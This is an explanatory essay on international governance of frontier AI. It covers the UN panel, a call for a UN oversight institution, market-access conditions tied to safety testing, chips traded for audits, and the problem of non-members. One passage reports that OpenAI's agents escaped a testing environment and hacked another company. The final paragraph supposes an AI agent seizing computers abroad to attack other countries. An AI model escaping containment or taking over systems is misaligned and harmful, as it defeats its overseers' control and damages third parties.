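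In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular "global dialogue" on its governance. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said soon afterwards that American opposition would make it hard to go beyond statements.

In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway made a more ambitious proposal. Their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders support it, from countries including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. The leaders of the United States,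 China, Britain and France were not among them. In his speech to the General Assembly the next day, Donald Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Countries without frontier developers would lose almost nothing by accepting a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this ban as an example at a Security Council meeting that France called on 23 September, where he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France may have wanted to lead an initiative of its own, and adds that Britain preferred to develop standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

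| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | Political | Low; broad definitions and few specific duties | None; working groups only |
| Paris Call | Political | Moderate for developers, lower for states | None; independent experts test models but cannot bind states |
| Council of Europe convention | Legally binding once in force, for parties | Low to moderate; mostly principles | Low; reports to a conference of the parties |
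| UN panel and dialogue | None on AI development | Low | Low; experts report but cannot direct |
| Call for a UN institution | Political | Low; no thresholds yet | None yet, but potentially high |

A state can sign several of these. Australia, Singapore and the UAE have backed both the San Francisco Declaration and the call for a UN institution, which keeps them close to the United States while still supporting wider rules. Signing requires little of a state while the texts stay vague. The choice will become harder if the working groups start to write common export controls, or if a UN body gains the power to inspect data centres.

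### Safety tests as a condition of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that middle powers could use access to their markets to obtain firmer commitments from AI companies. Under their proposal, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements. These would include mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports, and agree on a common agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

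The European Union already does some of this alone. Its AI Act requires developers that sell the most heavily trained general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But it doesn't require an outside tester to approve a model before its release. LaForge and Orr's version would require more of companies and apply in more countries.

Countries gain leverage by pooling their markets because a company can give up a small one. Suppose each of eight countries is worth 2 to a developer, and meeting their safety requirements costs it 9. The developer would leave a country that imposed the requirements by itself, but the eight together are worth 16, so it complies. It would still comply if three countries dropped out, but not if four did. If the American government then punished compliance in a way that cost the company 6, the total cost would rise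 to 15, and the company would stop complying if even one country left.

Washington could also put pressure on the countries, for example by threatening tariffs or slower chip licences. In a related case, Stanford FSI thinks Washington might try to use separate deals with individual countries to thwart attempts to build an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The group would therefore need more than the minimum number of members, and the members with the largest markets would have to be hard to win over with such deals.

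The threat to exclude a company must also be credible. A country that would get 12 units of benefit a year from a new model loses 1 if testing delays it by a month, but loses all 12 if the company stays out of its market for a year, so its government may give in before the company does. The government can hold out more easily if an older or open model is good enough for most purposes. Stanford FSI considers whether such models are good enough to be one of the main uncertainties in national AI strategies.

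This proposal could work without the American government's support, because American companies want to sell abroad. Several of them accepted independent testing in the Paris Call, so a market rule would partly make existing promises a condition of sale. It would matter more for Google and Meta, which did not sign. Chinese companies that sell services abroad would also have to accept testing or lose the market, but a developer that publishes its weights may not need permission to enter. The group could forbid banks and public agencies from using an untested model, though it could hardly stop people from downloading it.

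Market access also gives buyers little control over what a company does before it has anything to sell. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked another company in July 2026. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent that. The audits that LaForge and Orr propose could also cover training and internal use, but companies would resist this more strongly, and the American government might treat foreign auditors in American laboratories as a security risk.

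### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield proposes selling advanced chips only to countries with certified AI regulation. Importing countries would accept audits and in return qualify to buy the chips, a bargain much like the one in the NPT.

A country that qualifies to buy chips may still not get them, just as the NPT obliges no particular supplier to sell a reactor. It should therefore ask for delivery dates, quantities, and a rule that exporters may refuse a certified buyer only on stated grounds. Stanford FSI considers a similar deal, in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier AI in return for safety commitments, and finds that many governments do not trust Washington to keep such a promise for long.

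Exporters also take a risk, because the chips they have sold keep working after sales stop. Suppose a country has 40,000 chips, replaces a quarter of them each year, and expels the auditors. Even if exporters stop selling at once, it still has 30,000 working chips a year later, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This slow decline would also protect an honest country if a supplier cut it off unfairly. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would let exporters respond faster, but they would also give exporters the kill switch that importers fear. A compromise would be to require the consent of several governments, including some importers, before anyone could switch off the chips.

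Few chip bargains could work without the United States, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and American export rules cover many chips made elsewhere. The November rule already makes access conditional, mainly on keeping the chips from Chinese and other restricted companies rather than on safe development. Importers would have to persuade Washington to sell on different terms.

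China's absence would matter less while its own chips are scarce. If Chinese companies could later export large numbers of good chips without safeguards, buyers would have less reason to accept audits, just as Russian reactor sales let Egypt avoid an Additional Protocol.

### How non-members could undermine an agreement

The damage a non-member can do depends on what the agreement limits. Incident reporting is useful even if many countries stay out. Safety tests protect a member's own users from untested services, although an unsafe model running abroad could still attack that member's networks. A training cap is much more vulnerable, because one country with 30,000 suitable chips and cheap electricity could host a training run that every member had forbidden. Companies might move there to avoid the cap, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lax rules.

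Members can limit what countries that stay out can buy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Its early members included most of the large producers, so staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. An AI agreement that included the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could put similar pressure on nonmembers by restricting chip sales, at least until China could supply them. If only chip buyers joined, they could restrict access to their own markets but not the supply of chips.

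Non-members can also get some of the benefits without accepting the obligations of membership. Anyone will be able to read the test results that the Paris signatories publish, and fewer accidents would make every country safer. These shared benefits are a good reason to publish the results, but they weaken the incentive to join. Members could reserve other benefits for themselves, such as training for testers, confidential warnings about security flaws and votes on future standards. Warnings that could prevent an attack on a hospital or a power grid should probably go to everyone, because an AI agent that takes over computers in a non-member country can use them to attack members.
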